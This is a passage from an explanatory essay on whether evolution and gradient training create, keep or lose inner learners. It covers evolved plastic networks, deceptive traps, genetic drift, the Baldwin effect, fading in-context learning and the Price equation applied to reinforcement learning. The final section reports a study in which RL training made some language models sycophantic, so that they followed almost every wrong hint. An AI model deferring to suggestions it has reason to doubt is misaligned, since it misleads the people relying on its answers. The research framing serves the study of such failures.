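where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the two neurons, $\eta$ is a small constant, and $m_i$ is a signal from special *modulatory* neurons. Suppose light 1 is on, the network presses lever B, and this is correct. If a modulatory neuron passes on the reward, $m_i$ is positive and the connection between light 1 and lever B gets stronger. If B is wrong, $m_i$ is negative and the connection weakens. The formula alone does not make a network learn. Evolution had to find wiring that carried the reward signal to the right connections and changed only those for the lever the network had just pressed.

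Tonelli and Mouret compared three encodings. The *direct* encoding had a separate entry for every neuron and connection. In the *map-based* encoding, one entry could create a group of four identical neurons, and another could connect two groups with the same weight on every connection. The third encoding used a mathematical function that takes the positions of two neurons and returns the weight between them, which tends to give neurons in similar positions similar connections. (Users of the website Picbreeder evolved images with the same kind of function.) The last two encodings are *generative* because they describe how to build a network instead of listing its parts.

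During evolution, Tonelli and Mouret scored each network on between one and seven of the 256 sets. They ran each combination of encoding and number of sets 30 times, or 630 runs in all. Each run had 400 networks per generation and lasted up to 4,000 generations. They then tested the networks with perfect scores on all 256 sets. A network that ignored the rewards and always gave the same four answers would get a quarter of its answers right.

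With the direct encoding, evolution needed at least six sets to produce networks that learned as generally as those it produced from two sets with the map-based encoding. The function-based encoding generally fell in between.

To see why, suppose a simplified network has a changeable link from each light to each lever, 16 in all. If evolution tests only two sets, each light has at most two correct levers, so at most eight links ever need to get stronger. Whether the other eight work doesn't affect fitness, so a direct encoding may leave some of them out. With the map-based encoding, the entry that creates one link creates all 16, so the untested links work too. Six random sets would use about 13 of the 16 links, leaving only about three that a direct encoding could lack without affecting fitness.

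Tonelli and Mouret call the untested connections "spandrels", biologists' term for by-products that selection did not directly favour. They measured how regular each network was by counting the ways to swap its neurons without changing the wiring. All the map-based networks had at least one such symmetry, as did 80% to 100% of the function-based ones. For the direct encoding, the share rose from 20% with one set to between 60% and 70% with six or more. Among directly encoded networks, the symmetric ones also learned more sets.

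Symmetry was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score, though. One network with the direct encoding scored 0.99 out of 1 with hardly any symmetry, by using a single modulatory neuron to control all its changeable connections. A highly symmetric network with the function-based encoding scored only 0.70. The task also suits regular wiring unusually well, because every light and every lever works the same way. If one light always meant danger and needed a fixed response, treating it like the others could be a disadvantage.

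These networks learn by strengthening connections that led to a reward. They don't need to search, that is, to predict what each lever would do and compare the results. All three encodings produced networks that learned, and the encoding mainly affected how far the learning extended beyond the tested cases. An encoding can therefore give a system general abilities that selection never tested, which matters for the argument about inner optimizers.

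### Few rules for many connections

If every connection has its own learning rule, evolution has to find each rule separately. Risi and Stanley (2010), in *Indirectly Encoding Neural Plasticity as a Pattern of Local Rules*, proposed encoding the rules as a pattern across the network to avoid this. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, found another way to shrink the encoding and compared it with larger ones.

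They started from a rule that changes a connection's weight by

$$\Delta w = m\,(Axy + Bx + Cy + D),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons and $m$ is a modulatory signal. Usually, each connection has its own $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. Wang and colleagues' main network had 15 inputs and 64 internal neurons, which also connected to each other. This makes 5,056 connections, so evolution would have to set 20,224 numbers.

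The smaller encoding assigns its numbers to neurons. For example, $A$ for a connection is the product of one number from the sending neuron and one from the receiving neuron. This reduces the 20,224 numbers to 828. Including the network's other evolved parts, evolution had to set 1,347 numbers, which controlled 5,120 weights and activities that changed during the network's life.

Each network had to find the goal in a random maze and saw only the nine squares around its position. It had eight attempts of up to 200 steps each and could use what it learned on one attempt in the next. The changeable weights were random at the start of each life, so evolution could not store a ready-made policy in them. Wang and colleagues evolved each type of network for at least 15,000 generations and tested the best on 2,048 new mazes of each size.

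One comparison was with LSTMs, a common type of network with built-in memory. Their weights stayed fixed during each life, so they could remember a maze only through their internal activity. In 9-by-9 mazes, the best LSTM did slightly better than the best network with changeable weights. In 15-by-15 and 21-by-21 mazes it did worse, although evolution had set more than 20,000 parameters for it. The fixed-weight networks typically started well and stopped improving by the third attempt, whereas the best networks with changeable weights started badly and improved for longer.

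The small encoding also did better than the ordinary rules in a network of the same size. The ordinary rules can do everything the compressed ones can, so the problem was finding good settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that 20,224 numbers may be too many for their evolutionary algorithm to tune, or that networks with so many evolved numbers may adapt too closely to the 12 mazes used in each generation. A network with only 16 internal neurons and ordinary rules, which needed 2,119 evolved numbers, also did very well in the two smaller mazes.

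Compression helped only up to a point. Performance fell sharply in two networks for which evolution set just 707 and 809 numbers. These networks also had far fewer changeable weights than the main one, so either the small encoding or the small network could explain the drop. Because Wang and colleagues evolved each type of network only twice, small differences between types may be due to chance.

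The experiment shows that a short code can build a capable learner, but not that a bottleneck makes evolution favour learning over fixed behaviour. The network's starting weights were random, so it had little to rely on besides learning. Better routes on later attempts also don't require search, because an agent could find them by strengthening its tendency to make the turns that led to the goal, without comparing routes.

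### Compressing a finished skill

A bottleneck can also produce innate skill rather than a learner. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that many animals have complicated skills soon after birth. A spider can build a web and a whale can swim with little or no practice. Natural selection should favour such skills because an animal has to survive its first hours before it can benefit from learning.

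To model this, they compressed a neural network's weights into a much smaller artificial "genome". With starting weights decoded from this genome, the network performs well without further training. Here the short description specifies a finished skill, so the bottleneck favours regularities in the wiring rather than a process that works out what to do during life.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the same approach to two memory tasks. In one, a network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must report whether the last $n$ digits contain an odd number of 1s, for every $n$ from 2 up to a maximum $N$. In the other, it must report whether the latest digit matches the one $n$ steps earlier. The network is a chain of modules. Training starts with one module for $n = 2$ and adds a copy for the next $n$ each time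 accuracy passes 98%.

The copies share the same internal connections, but the weights of the connections from each module to the next still have to be set. Hamidi and colleagues compared training each of these weights directly with training a small network that generates them. This network takes the index numbers of the two neurons and the module, and returns the weight of the connection between the neurons.

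With modules of 80 neurons and $N = 40$, there are 38 links between modules, each with 6,400 weights, for a total of about 243,000. A generating network of the size Hamidi and colleagues used has only about 3,000 adjustable numbers, and it hardly grows as modules are added, while the number of directly trained weights grows in proportion. Training the generating network and training the weights directly both solved the tasks. The generated connections were much the same from one link to the next, whereas the directly trained ones had nothing in common. When the weights were randomly disturbed, the generated networks kept more of their accuracy than the directly trained ones, as long as the modules had fewer than 60 neurons.

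The paper uses evolutionary language, but the study trained both versions with gradient descent. This makes it a useful test of the 2019 contrast, because it adds a funnel to a kind of training that normally lacks one. The funnel produced repetitive wiring but no sign of an inner learner, although the tasks had fixed rules and gave the network nothing new to learn.

Learning doesn't require a bottleneck either. Many of the transformers in the previous section learned from examples in their input, although gradient descent had set their weights directly. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, an online discussion, covers an earlier case in which researchers trained a network directly and it came to adjust its choices according to the rewards it received. One task was like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. A commenter objects that any good policy for this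 task must depend on what each machine has paid so far, so the learning was expected and is almost no evidence about whether the network runs a search.

The experiments give the 2019 conjecture little direct support. Generative encodings can make learning more general, and short codes can make learning rules easier to evolve. But the same kind of compression also produces fixed skills, and none of these studies tested whether bottlenecked systems search more often than directly encoded ones.

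### The deceptive trap

An encoding that makes a learner easy to describe may still leave it hard for evolution to reach. Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues studied this problem in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn* (2009), using a T-maze, where an agent goes down a corridor and turns left or right. Learning is useful because the better reward can change sides. But evolution can often improve an agent's score more quickly by giving it a fixed rule, and learning may never evolve if it would improve the score only slightly more. Risi and colleagues call this a *deceptive trap*.

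Suppose an agent makes 100 trips. One arm of the maze holds a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0.1. The large reward is on the left for trips 1 to 40, on the right for trips 41 to 60, and on the left again for the rest. Consider three agents that all turn left on the first trip:

| Behaviour | Large rewards | Small rewards | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 80 | 20 | 82 |
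| Switch sides after every trip | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Switch sides only after a small reward | 98 | 2 | 98.2 |

The last agent learns where the large reward is and makes only two mistakes, one after each change. Suppose evolution starts with the agent that always turns left. One mutation makes it switch sides after every trip, and another makes the switch depend on a small reward. The first mutation lowers the score from 82 to 55, so selection removes it before the second can arise. No single mutation improves the agent that always turns left, even though a better agent exists.

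The benefit of learning also depends on how often the reward moves. If the large reward were on the right for only two trips, the learner and the agent that always turns left would both score 98.2, because each would miss the large reward twice. The learner would miss it once when it moved and again when it moved back, and the fixed agent would miss it on both trips when it was on the right. Selection on performance would then not favour learning, even if the search could easily reach it.

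*Novelty search* avoids the trap by ignoring performance. It keeps a record of earlier behaviours and favours candidates that do something different from them. A common measure of novelty is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, y_i),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the $k$ behaviours most similar to $x$ among those on record and in the current population, and $d$ measures how different two behaviours are. In the example, $d$ could be the number of trips on which two agents turn in different directions. If always turning left is the only behaviour on record, another agent that always turns left has a novelty of 0, however different its wiring is. The agent that switches sides after every trip has a novelty of 50, so it survives despite its low score, and a mutation can then turn it into a learner.

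Risi and colleagues varied how deceptive the T-maze was and found that novelty search did significantly better than selection on performance. They attribute this to the difference in behaviour between agents that learn and agents that don't, which novelty search can use even when it adds little reward. In *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) examined the intermediate steps and identified behaviours that could lead to learning, which novelty search found and selection on performance missed.

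*Born to Learn* (2017), a survey of evolved networks that change during their lives, describes another experiment that fits this explanation. Evolution first produced agents that explored regardless of reward, and learning from reward then evolved earlier than it otherwise did. Exploration seems to have helped learning evolve, perhaps because an agent has to visit both arms before it can learn from the difference between them.

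The survey also covers John Bullinaria's proposal that learning requires long periods of parental protection. A learner may be helpless at first, as Wang and colleagues' networks were in their first mazes, so a fixed rule that works from birth could outcompete it before learning becomes useful. Protection makes those early mistakes less harmful, which changes the conditions of selection rather than the encoding.

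Novelty search is itself limited by how someone chooses to describe behaviour. If the record in the T-maze example held only the number of left turns, the learner would have 80, the same as an agent that turns right on every fifth trip regardless of reward, and novelty search could not distinguish between them. It also cannot favour an inner optimizer over a heuristic policy that makes all the same choices, because it compares only behaviour.

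How often selection on performance alone gets caught in such a trap depends on the routes available. The RNA studies suggest that neutral changes may provide a way around a valley. Learning can also help evolution find a target it would otherwise miss, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. Gradient descent follows different routes than a population of mutants does, but a solution that forms early can also block another, as in Gibson and colleagues' transformers.

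Changing the encoding can also make good solutions easier for evolution to reach. In *Meta-Learning an Evolvable Developmental Encoding*, Montero, Plantec and colleagues (2024) evolved the genotype-phenotype map itself. Their system grows a small maze from a string of eight letters, using a four-letter alphabet. An inner evolutionary process varies the strings to find good and varied mazes. An outer process varies the growth rules and favours those that help the inner process succeed. As the rules evolved, the inner process found good mazes faster, even though the strings' length and alphabet stayed the same. The system grew mazes, not agents to solve them, so whether the same method would make learners easier to find is untested.

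The Skinner box experiment cannot show how much the encoding contributes to escaping the trap, because Tonelli and Mouret rewarded novelty as well as performance under all three encodings. They did this to keep evolution from settling too early on one solution. Their results show that a generative encoding helps learning generalize when evolution also rewards new behaviour. If they had selected on performance alone, evolution might have stopped at fixed responses under any of the three encodings.

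## Can drift keep or remove an inner learner?

Once evolution has produced a learner, chance affects whether it lasts, because in a finite population some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck. Suppose 300 of 1,000 individuals carry a variant. If the variant has no effect on fitness, the number of carriers in the next generation will have a standard deviation of about 14. A 0.1% fitness advantage would add only about 0.2 carriers per generation on average.

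The small gains add up over time, while the random changes partly cancel. But selection has limited time, because by luck alone one version or the other disappears, after about 1,200 generations on average in this example. If a variant changes fitness by a proportion $s$ and starts with a share $p$ of the population, its chance of eventually taking over is about

$$\frac{1-e^{-2Nsp}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

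Here $N$ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealized population in which chance has as strong an effect as in the real one. It is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals.

With $N = 1{,}000$, a neutral variant that starts with 300 carriers has a 30% chance of taking over. A fitness advantage of 0.01% raises that chance to 32%, an advantage of 0.1% to 52%, and an advantage of 1% to more than 99%. A variant that lowers fitness by 0.1% still has a 13% chance. Selection therefore reliably favours or removes a variant only if $N$ times the size of the fitness difference $s$ is well above 1. Below that, the outcome depends mostly on luck.

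### How learning guides evolution

Learning can help evolution find a solution that it would hardly ever find otherwise. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms whose neural networks have 20 possible connections. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about one million) possible wirings raises fitness. A wiring with 19 correct settings is no fitter than one with ten, so selection can't favor wirings that are closer to the solution. In the simulation, evolution without learning never found the correct wiring.

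Each gene in the model fixes one connection correctly, fixes it wrongly, or leaves it to learning. On each learning trial, the organism sets all its learnable connections at random and keeps those settings if the whole network works. The network cannot work if even one connection is fixed wrongly.

*The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993), named after the symbol for learnable genes, reanalyses a model in which 1,000 individuals each get up to 1,000 trials. At the start, half the genes are learnable, a quarter are fixed correctly and a quarter are fixed incorrectly. About one random individual in 1,800 finds the working network during its life, compared with about one in a million if genes fixed every connection at random.

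An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. One that succeeds has a fitness of 20, minus 0.019 for each trial it used. If $q$ connections are learnable and the rest are right, each trial succeeds with probability $2^{-q}$, so the expected fitness is

$$F(q) = 20 - 0.019 \times 2^q\left[1-(1-2^{-q})^{1000}\right].$$

The term after 0.019 is the expected number of trials. Fitness is about 1.3 with 15 learnable connections, 7.9 with ten and 19.4 with five. Each connection that evolution fixes correctly shortens the learning and raises fitness, so selection can now favor it. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the model, describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. In this process, which biologists call the *Baldwin effect*, selection gradually replaces learned settings with inherited ones, although nothing an organism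 learns enters its genes.

Learning also helps a good combination survive sexual reproduction, which mixes the genes of two parents. Without learning, an organism with all 20 connections right has on average fewer than one child that also gets all 20 right, so the combination dies out even if evolution finds it. With learning, the average is above one, because children can learn some of the settings they did not inherit.

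Learning in the model mainly reduces the number of organisms needed, rather than the number of guesses. A population of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each can make a million guesses in one generation, nearly as many as there are possible wirings. But a learning trial takes far less time and energy than producing a new individual. Hinton and Nowlan also acknowledge that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have no good route. The RNA studies found that good routes are often plentiful.

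This learner is closer to an inner optimizer than the lever-pressing networks, because it tries alternatives and stops when it recognizes a good one. But Hinton and Nowlan built in both the trials and the ability to recognize success, so their simulation shows how a learner can help evolution without showing how evolution would produce one.

### Why some connections stay learnable

The correct wiring never changes in this model, so once evolution has found it, learning only adds delay. Selection should then replace every learnable gene with a correct one. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, however, the share of learnable genes levelled off at about 45%. They explained that a few trials are nearly always enough to learn the last few settings, so there is little selection pressure to inherit them.

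Harvey calculated that the last learnable connection lowers fitness by only 0.19%. An organism with one learnable connection needs two trials on average, which gives it a fitness of 19.962. Harvey scores an organism with no learnable connections at 20, as if it succeeded before its first trial. If the fully inherited network also needed one trial to succeed, the reduction would be about 0.1%.

With 1,000 individuals, $Ns$ is therefore 1.9 under Harvey's scoring and about 0.95 under the alternative, both close to the detection limit. If half the population starts with the connection fixed correctly and half starts with it learnable, the learnable version replaces the fixed one in 13% of cases under Harvey's scoring and 28% under the alternative.

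In 20 runs of 500 generations, Harvey found that between 6% and 20% of genes remained learnable, or about two of the 20 positions on average. Harvey could not explain the original 45%, but suggested that the program may have had a quirk or that the graph may have been only a rough sketch. In 19 of the runs, at least one position had become learnable in every member of the population. Without mutation, selection cannot reverse this, because no member carries a different allele at that position.

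Drift alone does not explain all these cases. In one run, four positions became learnable in every member of the population. Fixing one of them correctly would then have raised fitness by about 0.8%, so $Ns$ is nearly 8. If the learnable and correctly fixed versions started with equal shares, drift would keep the learnable one only about once in 2,000 times.

Harvey's explanation is *hitchhiking*, in which a trait that selection does not favour spreads because it occurs together with one that selection does favour. The first organism to find the working network can be nearly 20 times as fit as the others. Within about ten generations, half or more of the population's genes typically come from that organism, including whichever of its genes happened to be learnable. If this leaves only 5% of the population with the right version of a gene, that version disappears 46% of the time, even with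 a 0.8% advantage.

So drift and hitchhiking can preserve learning that no longer helps, but here they preserve only the last few learnable settings. The model includes no fitness penalty for the machinery of learning. If the machinery reduced fitness by 1%, $Ns$ would be 10 and selection would nearly always remove it once a fully inherited network was available.

### In-context learning that fades

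Neural networks can also lose a learner during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled characters followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight were examples of the unlabelled character, so the network could copy their label. Every character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead.

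To find out which method a network used, they tested it on characters randomly relabeled as 0 or 1. Memorized labels are useless on this test, so a network that does better than chance must be learning from the examples in its input. Networks first acquired this ability and then gradually lost it. Earlier experiments had missed this decline because they stopped after 500,000 training steps, while the new ones ran for up to 50 million.

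The training loss kept falling as the ability faded, which is hard to reconcile with pure drift. Pure drift has no preferred direction, so it should remove the learner in some runs and keep it in others, but Singh and colleagues ran every experiment from two random starts and saw no qualitative difference between them. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports the same gradual decline in another classification task.

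Both methods can label every training example correctly, but the loss can still favour one because it also depends on how confident the network is. Giving the right label a probability of 99.9% instead of 99% lowers the loss. Singh and colleagues suggested that memorized labels have a small advantage because matching one drawing of a character to a different drawing is always slightly imprecise.

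A later experiment supports this. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used the same drawing for the example in the input and the character to be labelled, which makes matching easier but leaves memorizing as hard as before. In-context learning then persisted in a small network and showed no sign of fading in a larger one.

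In the 2025 paper's two-layer transformers, the method that finally replaces the learner combines memory with context. The network remembers which label belongs to each character, but gives that label only if it appears in the input. For example, training might pair character X with label 24 and Y with 25, and a test input might then swap the labels. A network that learns from context answers 25 for X, while one that uses this final method answers 24.

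Both methods use the second layer to find a label in the input and copy it to the output, but they differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each character to the label that follows it. It stops doing so later in training. When the researchers combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier stages, the networks still switched from one method to the other at the same points in training.

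This shared part also helps the learner appear. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve learned very slowly, but they learned quickly when given a finished second layer from a network that had ended up using memory. A second layer from a network trained only to use memory also helped, but only if it came from the middle of that training. Earlier ones had not formed enough of the shared part, and later ones were probably too specialized. In these transformers, a partly formed memorizing solution makes learning easier to reach and then displaces it, whereas in Hinton and Nowlan's model learning makes a fixed solution easier to reach.

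*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also finds that in-context learning competes with memorized associations in two-layer transformers. None of these experiments shows that large language models will lose in-context learning. Singh and colleagues found that it faded more slowly when there were more kinds of character, and later when some were much more common than others. Text has many different words with very unequal frequencies, which may be why nobody had reported fading in large language models by 2023.

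### What weight decay does

*Weight decay* is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, it replaces the loss $L(w)$ with

$$L(w) + c\sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore receive different scores if one of them needs larger weights.

In the 2023 experiments, in-context learning faded even without weight decay, so weight decay was not the cause. With moderate weight decay, in-context learning did not fade for as long as the researchers trained, and the memorized labels began to fade instead. The researchers concluded that in-context learning solves the task with smaller weights than memorization does. Weight decay that was too strong brought the fading back, apparently because it impaired the network in general.

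Weight decay on the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the input, did not stop the fading. It helped when applied to the layers that process the images, or to the layers where other research suggests transformers store facts. This fits the idea that weight decay protected the learner by penalizing memorization.

Weight decay could also remove a learner. If a circuit doesn't affect the loss, nothing stops its weights from shrinking. In plain gradient descent, weights that lose one part in 100,000 at every step fall below 0.005% of their original size after a million steps. By contrast, a gene with no effect on fitness can stay common for a long time by chance, as the learnable genes did in Harvey's runs.

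### Trading volume for a better fit

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of fading. It uses the task from Raventós and colleagues, in which a network can either memorize the hidden lists of numbers or estimate a new list by ridge regression. Networks trained with 16 to 128 lists approached ridge regression and then left it for memorizing, while those trained with 362 or more approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

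The explanation is a trade-off between fit and the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Bayesian sampling favors the solution with the smaller $\lambda$ until there are enough examples for a better fit to outweigh it. Here the general method should have the smaller $\lambda$, and memorizing should fit better, so sampling should switch from the general method to memorizing as the number of examples grows. With more lists, memorizing's advantage in fit should shrink and its $\lambda$ should rise, and both changes delay the switch.

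Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for their trained networks. For the memorizing networks, $\lambda$ rose with the number of lists and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary general solution began to appear. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 lists, perhaps because those networks memorized the lists only approximately.

The trade-off also implies that networks should always end up memorizing, but those trained with 362 or more lists never moved from ridge regression to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether those networks lacked the capacity to memorize, needed more training, or showed a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. Results from Wurgaft and colleagues make insufficient training more plausible. In a task that is essentially guessing the mixture of balls in an urn, the time before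 memorizing became dominant grew faster than the number of urns. Even with many urns, their networks kept moving slowly towards memorizing.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain fading without two competing circuits. They studied kernel regression on the same task and found the same rise and fall. Kernel regression combines a fixed set of features, so it cannot form new circuits.

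As the amount of data grows, kernel regression learns simple parts of the memorizing solution before complicated ones. It first predicts from the average of all the training lists. Then it learns to estimate the current list from the examples in the input, a method that also works for new lists. Finally, it learns finer details of the training lists, which pull its estimates towards those lists. On this account, the general method is roughly an unfinished version of the memorizing one.

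Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers by changing the training lists but keeping their number at 256. When they removed one of the finer details, *kurtosis* (a measure that reflects how often extreme values occur), the networks kept the general method throughout training. Networks trained on lists with reduced kurtosis still memorized them, but later than usual. The number of tasks may therefore matter mainly because a larger random sample has fewer peculiarities to memorize.

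This account may not cover the handwriting experiments, where the first layer visibly changed its function. But in all these cases the learner fades because the alternative fits the training data better. Drift would describe this better if both fit equally well and nothing else in training favored either one.

### Random changes that favour flat regions

Even when two solutions perform equally well, random changes can favour one of them. Biologists call one form of this *survival of the flattest*. Suppose a genome mutates with probability $U$ per generation, a fraction $\nu$ of mutations are neutral, and the rest are fatal. A lineage whose unmutated members have fitness $w$ then grows in proportion to

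$$w\,[1-U(1-\nu)].$$

Suppose one lineage has $w = 1$ and $\nu = 0.2$, and another has $w = 0.95$ and $\nu = 0.7$. If 2% of genomes mutate, the fitter lineage grows faster (0.984 versus 0.944). If 20% mutate, the more robust lineage grows faster (0.893 versus 0.840).

If both lineages have the same $w$, the robust one has an advantage at any mutation rate, but the detection limit still applies. With $U = 0.001$, its advantage is only about 0.05%, so selection would have little effect in a population much smaller than 2,000.

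Gradient descent has a similar tendency, although it usually trains only one network. For example, suppose a network computes $abx$ from an input $x$, the correct output is always 0, and the training labels contain random errors. When $a$ is 0, the output is correct for any value of $b$. If $b$ is 3, the label errors in a batch might push $a$ to either 0.1 or −0.1. If $x^2$ averages 1, the expected loss contains the term $a^2b^2/2$, whose slope with respect to $b$ is $a^2b$. That slope is 0.03 in both cases, because $a$ is squared. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step lowers $b$ by 0.003 on average.

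Over many steps, $b$ moves towards 0, where errors in $a$ raise the loss least. Every network along this path has the same loss when $a$ is 0, so a loss curve would hardly show the movement. If the labels contained no errors and the network fitted every example exactly, the noise would disappear and $b$ would no longer be pushed towards 0.

A preference for flat regions could therefore preserve or remove an inner learner, depending on whether the learner or its alternative better tolerates small changes to the weights. Estimates by Carroll and colleagues suggest that the general method tolerates them better when there are many tasks. This might not hold for search, which may depend on many parts working together. Flatness can also vary among networks that run the same algorithm, because doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes how sensitive the network's output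 is to each weight.

### Does selection favour the ability to adapt?

A more ambitious hypothesis, *selection for selectability*, holds that over long periods selection favours encodings in which random mutations tend to produce useful changes. If so, selection could shape features that do not affect present performance, possibly including an unused capacity to learn.

Suppose an animal's habitat alternates between snow and bare ground every 1,000 generations, and each favours a different combination of coat colour and thickness. In one lineage, a single mutation changes both traits. It adapts 20 generations sooner than a lineage that needs two mutations. If being poorly adapted costs 5% of fitness, the average advantage per generation is

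$$\frac{20\times 0.05}{1{,}000} = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. This is near the detection limit for a population of 1,000 and far above it for a million.

A variant that is advantageous on average can still be lost before the habitat changes, because it has no advantage until then. A new variant with no immediate benefit has only about a 0.2% chance of surviving for 1,000 generations, even in a large population. If the variant reduces fitness before the change, its chances are usually worse, unless the population is so small that selection barely affects it.

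Sexual reproduction is another obstacle because it can separate a gene that makes useful mutations more likely from the mutations it helped produce. When they end up in different descendants, selection for those mutations doesn't spread the gene. The hypothesis is more plausible for organisms that reproduce asexually, or for genes that lie close together and so are usually inherited together.

These objections don't rule out a weaker claim, that encodings often become easier to adapt even though selection doesn't favour adaptability for its own sake. A spare copy of a gene may do so little harm that selection does not remove it, and later mutations can give the copy a new function. A change that helps immediately can also happen to make later changes easier.

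Supporters of the hypothesis point to a similarity between the equations for evolution and for training. In quantitative genetics, the change in a population's average traits over one generation is

$$\Delta \bar z = G\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of selection on each trait and $G$ describes how the traits vary together among relatives. For a small step of gradient descent, the change in a network's outputs is approximately

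$$\Delta f = -\eta K\nabla_f L,$$

where $\nabla_f L$ is how the loss changes with each output, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $K$ describes how changes to the weights move the outputs together. Both equations multiply the pressure to change by the changes currently available. But the hypothesis is about how $G$ or $K$ itself evolves, which neither equation describes.

Training alters $K$, sometimes in ways that make later learning easier. But ordinary gradient descent follows the current loss, so it doesn't reward a network for how quickly it will adapt later. A designer can add such a reward, as Montero and colleagues did for evolution by scoring growth rules on how well an inner evolutionary process worked with them.

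Hinton and Nowlan's model shows that a trait can help a population adapt without surviving for that reason. Learnable genes let evolution find the solution, but selection then replaced most of them with fixed ones. If the correct setting of one connection later reversed, organisms with the old setting fixed would drop from a fitness of 20 to 1, while those with only that connection still learnable would stay at 19.96. The remaining learnable genes could then save the population, although they had survived until then by drift and hitchhiking.

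## Does training on reward spread goals that it does not select for?

In Harvey's simulation, learnable genes spread partly because they happened to belong to a very successful organism. *Reinforcement learning* (RL), which trains a network by rewarding good results, can spread traits in a similar way. Developers now routinely apply RL to language models that have already learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader, usually automatic, scores them, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

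A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so we can treat its answers as a population in which each answer's share is its probability. A training step changes these shares, much as a generation of natural selection changes how common each variant is. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use this comparison to work out what happens to a trait that the reward ignores.

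### The Price equation

Let $P$ be the probability of an answer before a training step and $P'$ its probability afterwards. The ratio $\omega = P'/P$ measures how much the step favoured that answer. Let $s$ be the answer's score for some trait, such as 1 if it is written in a formal style and 0 if not. The average level of the trait is $T = \sum P s$, which in this example is the share of formal answers.

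If the score can also change during the step, from $s$ to $s + \Delta s$, the new average is $\sum P\omega(s + \Delta s)$. Writing $E$ for an average over the old population, the change is

$$\Delta T = E[\omega s] - E[s] + E[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

Because the shares add up to 1 both before and after, the average of $\omega$ is 1. The first two terms are therefore the covariance of $\omega$ and $s$:

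$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + E[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

This is the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The covariance, or selection term, is positive when answers with the trait gain share on average. The transmission term accounts for changes in the same answer's trait score. It is zero for any trait visible in the answer itself, since a formal answer is equally formal whichever version of the model writes it.

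Suppose a grader rewards only correct answers, but formal answers happen to be correct more often. One training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.3 and of each wrong answer by 0.8:

| Answer | Share before | $\omega$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, formal | 30% | 1.3 | 39% |
| Correct, informal | 10% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Wrong, formal | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Wrong, informal | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

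The share of formal answers rises from 50% to 55%, although the grader does not score style. The covariance gives the same rise of 0.05, since $E[\omega s]$ is 0.55 and $E[s]$ is 0.50. If half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones had been formal, the share would have stayed at 50%.

If training kept treating all correct answers alike until no wrong ones were left, the share of formal answers would level off at 75%, which is the share of correct answers that are formal. In a real network, it could end up higher or lower. The network's answers all depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one formal answer more likely may also make others more likely.

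Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but its selection term, averaged over training, is not zero. They compare this to the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. (Their other example, the long tail of the male widowbird, fits less well. In the experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more success in mating, so selection probably acted on the tail itself.)

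The equation is of limited use for studying inner optimizers because inner search is a property of the network, not of an answer. Suppose a training step replaces a heuristic policy with inner search but leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Then $\omega$ is 1 for every answer, the selection term is zero, and the whole change appears in the transmission term, which doesn't explain why it happened.

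### Learning to follow hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion weights. The model had to solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems, such as $(36+22)\times 6$, and was told that another person had suggested one of the four options. Only correct answers earned a reward. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and control runs had no suggestions. They did three runs of each kind, each with 12,800 training answers.

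To measure sycophancy, the researchers used 512 new questions and gave each one two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores about 0, and one that always follows them scores 1.

The score ended near 0 in the runs with no hints and in those with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. At 50% accuracy, one of the three models ended up following almost every wrong hint. At both 75% and 90%, two of the three did.

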